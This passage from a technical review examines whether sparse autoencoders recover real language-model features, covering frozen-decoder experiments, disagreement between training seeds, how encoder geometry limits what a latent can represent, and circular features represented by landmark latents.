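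SAEs for language models don't meet these conditions. They leave part of each activation unexplained, and nobody knows the right n or k. Hierarchies break the third condition because a child feature never occurs without its parent, and this makes absorption possible. Even when the conditions hold, finding the right dictionary can be very hard. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues point out in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that dictionary learning is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

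Training can also fail to recover features when the data contain enough information to identify them. In a synthetic test where all features were equally common, TopK autoencoders recovered nearly all of them, while the other three designs recovered almost none. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs recovered 7 to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. All four designs still explained about 71% of the variance.

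### Autoencoders with nearly frozen directions

Researchers usually judge SAEs trained on real models by indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether an SAE needs to learn its directions to do well on these tests. They trained three restricted versions of an SAE with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One had a fixed random decoder, and another had a fixed random encoder. In the third, "soft-frozen" version, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

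They used four measures:

- the share of variance explained;
- how well a language model could predict where a latent is active from a written description of it;
- how accurately the single best latent identified a concept such as sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5;
- how well swapping latents changed one fact without changing others, for example making the model place Paris in Japan while it still wrote that Parisians speak French.

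The descriptions predicted activity with an accuracy of 0.90 for the fully trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. The other scores, at an L0 of 160, were:

| BatchTopK SAE | Variance explained | Concept identification | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
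| Fixed random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they describe the restricted SAEs as matching the trained ones. Their headline comparison takes the best restricted version for each measure, but no single version did well on all of them. Across models, layers and designs, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better at identifying concepts in 21 of 30 and at editing in 20 of 30, with only three runs per setting.

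The restrictions are also weaker than they sound. An SAE with a fixed decoder still learns when each latent should activate, and concept identification depends only on those activations. The soft-frozen decoder doesn't have to stay random either. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any one feature direction, compared with about 0.02 for a typical pair of random directions in this space.

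The central result holds despite this objection. The researchers raised the minimum similarity between a latent and its starting direction to 0.95, which limited the latent's similarity to any feature perpendicular to that direction to about 0.31. The editing score fell only to 0.681 and the concept score to 0.637. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that the decoder directions match the model's features. Shi and colleagues make the related point that a latent can have an accurate description in words even if the network doesn't use that latent.

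### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), cited by Korznikov and colleagues, found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features when they start from different random weights. This suggests that training does not recover a unique set of directions.

Their training curves suggest one reason. After 10% of training, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its decoder directions still had a similarity of around 0.8 to their starting directions. If one latent in each of two runs moves towards the same feature and stops at a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction, the two latents have a similarity of only about 0.36 to each other, because their starting directions are almost perpendicular. SAEs can therefore reach most of their final explained variance before separate runs learn similar directions.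 The directions may match better by the end of training, when they have had longer to move.

If a model has more features than an SAE has latents, two runs may find different subsets of the real features, so a latent that appears in only one run may still be meaningful. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the latents are correct, because runs can share an error. Absorption lowers the loss in every run, so several runs could all learn a latent for "short" and a latent for words that start with S that doesn't fire on "short".

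### What each encoder assumes

The choice of encoder also limits which features an SAE can find. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, look at the set of activations that switch a latent on. For a latent to represent one concept cleanly, this set has to contain the activations with that concept and exclude the others. The shape of the set depends on the encoder, so each design works only for certain arrangements of concepts:

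| Encoder | Where a latent is active | Arrangement it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU or JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| TopK | Where its input is among the K largest | Concepts differ in angle and all need the same number of latents |
| SpaDE | Near a learned point | Concepts are far apart |

Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE themselves. Its encoder measures the distance from an activation to each of a set of learned points. It then turns these distances into latent values that are nonnegative, mostly zero, and add up to 1.

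"Projecting Assumptions: The Duality Between Sparse Autoencoders and Concept Geometry" tested the assumption that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the others. The test data were clusters of points in a plane, each standing for a concept, with some closer to the origin than others. A ReLU latent that covers a near cluster also covers anything farther out in the same direction, so no flat boundary can isolate the near one. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs detected a far cluster with a perfect F1 score of 1, but scored at most about 0.5 on a near one. SpaDE scored 1 on both.

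Another test used five clusters that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE used the same number of latents, K, for each cluster. Its error on a cluster fell below 20% of the variance only when K was larger than the cluster's dimension, so no small K suited all five. The other encoders used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters.

Similar differences appeared in a small transformer trained on artificial sentences, where the concepts were parts of speech, and in DINOv2, an image model, where the concepts were ten kinds of object. In both, SpaDE's latents matched single concepts best.

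These tests favour SpaDE because the concepts in them are mutually exclusive, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge. In superposition, several features are active together and their directions add up, so an activation with two features may be far from activations with either one alone. An encoder with a flat boundary handles this case more naturally than one based on distance. The tests support the narrower claim that SAEs with similar losses but different encoders can find different concepts, and that an SAE can miss a concept just because its encoder has the wrong shape for it.

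### Features that need more than one direction

Some features don't correspond to a single direction. Hindupur and colleagues cite Engels and others, who found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles in a plane. They also cite evidence that safety-related behaviour involves several directions, including refusal and role-playing, and that some features depend on a vector's length as well as its direction.

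A single latent represents a circle poorly. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, a readout along Monday's direction gives the same value for Sunday and Tuesday. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes two ways for a dictionary to represent such a curve. A small group of latents can span the space that contains it, or many latents can act as landmarks along it. SpaDE suits landmarks because its latent values add up to 1, which gives a weighted average of points. An ordinary SAE can use either method.

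The loss affects which one it uses. Suppose a feature is a point on a circle of radius 1, with all positions equally likely. The mean squared error, by direct calculation, is:

| Latents for the circle | Active at once | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 3, at 120 degrees | 2 | 0 |
| 4, evenly spaced | 1 | 0.18 |
| 7, evenly spaced | 1 | 0.06 |
| 12, evenly spaced | 1 | 0.02 |

With a fixed penalty for each active latent, twelve landmarks have a lower loss than the exact group of three when the penalty is above about 0.023. A stronger sparsity penalty therefore favours landmarks, and a wider SAE can keep reducing its error by adding more of them. Counting latents would then overestimate the number of features.

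The loss doesn't determine where the twelve latents lie on the circle. Rotating them all together leaves the error unchanged, so two training runs can produce different latents for the same feature and reconstruct it equally well. A feature with only seven values, such as the day of the week, is different because seven latents can each match one value exactly.

Landmarks may also contribute to the uneven leverage in released dictionaries. The leverages of all latents in one plane add up to at most 2, so if an SAE used 100 latents for a circle, their average leverage would be at most 0.02, compared with 0.0625 for a whole dictionary with 16 latents per dimension. One could test this explanation by checking whether the latents with the least leverage lie together in small subspaces.
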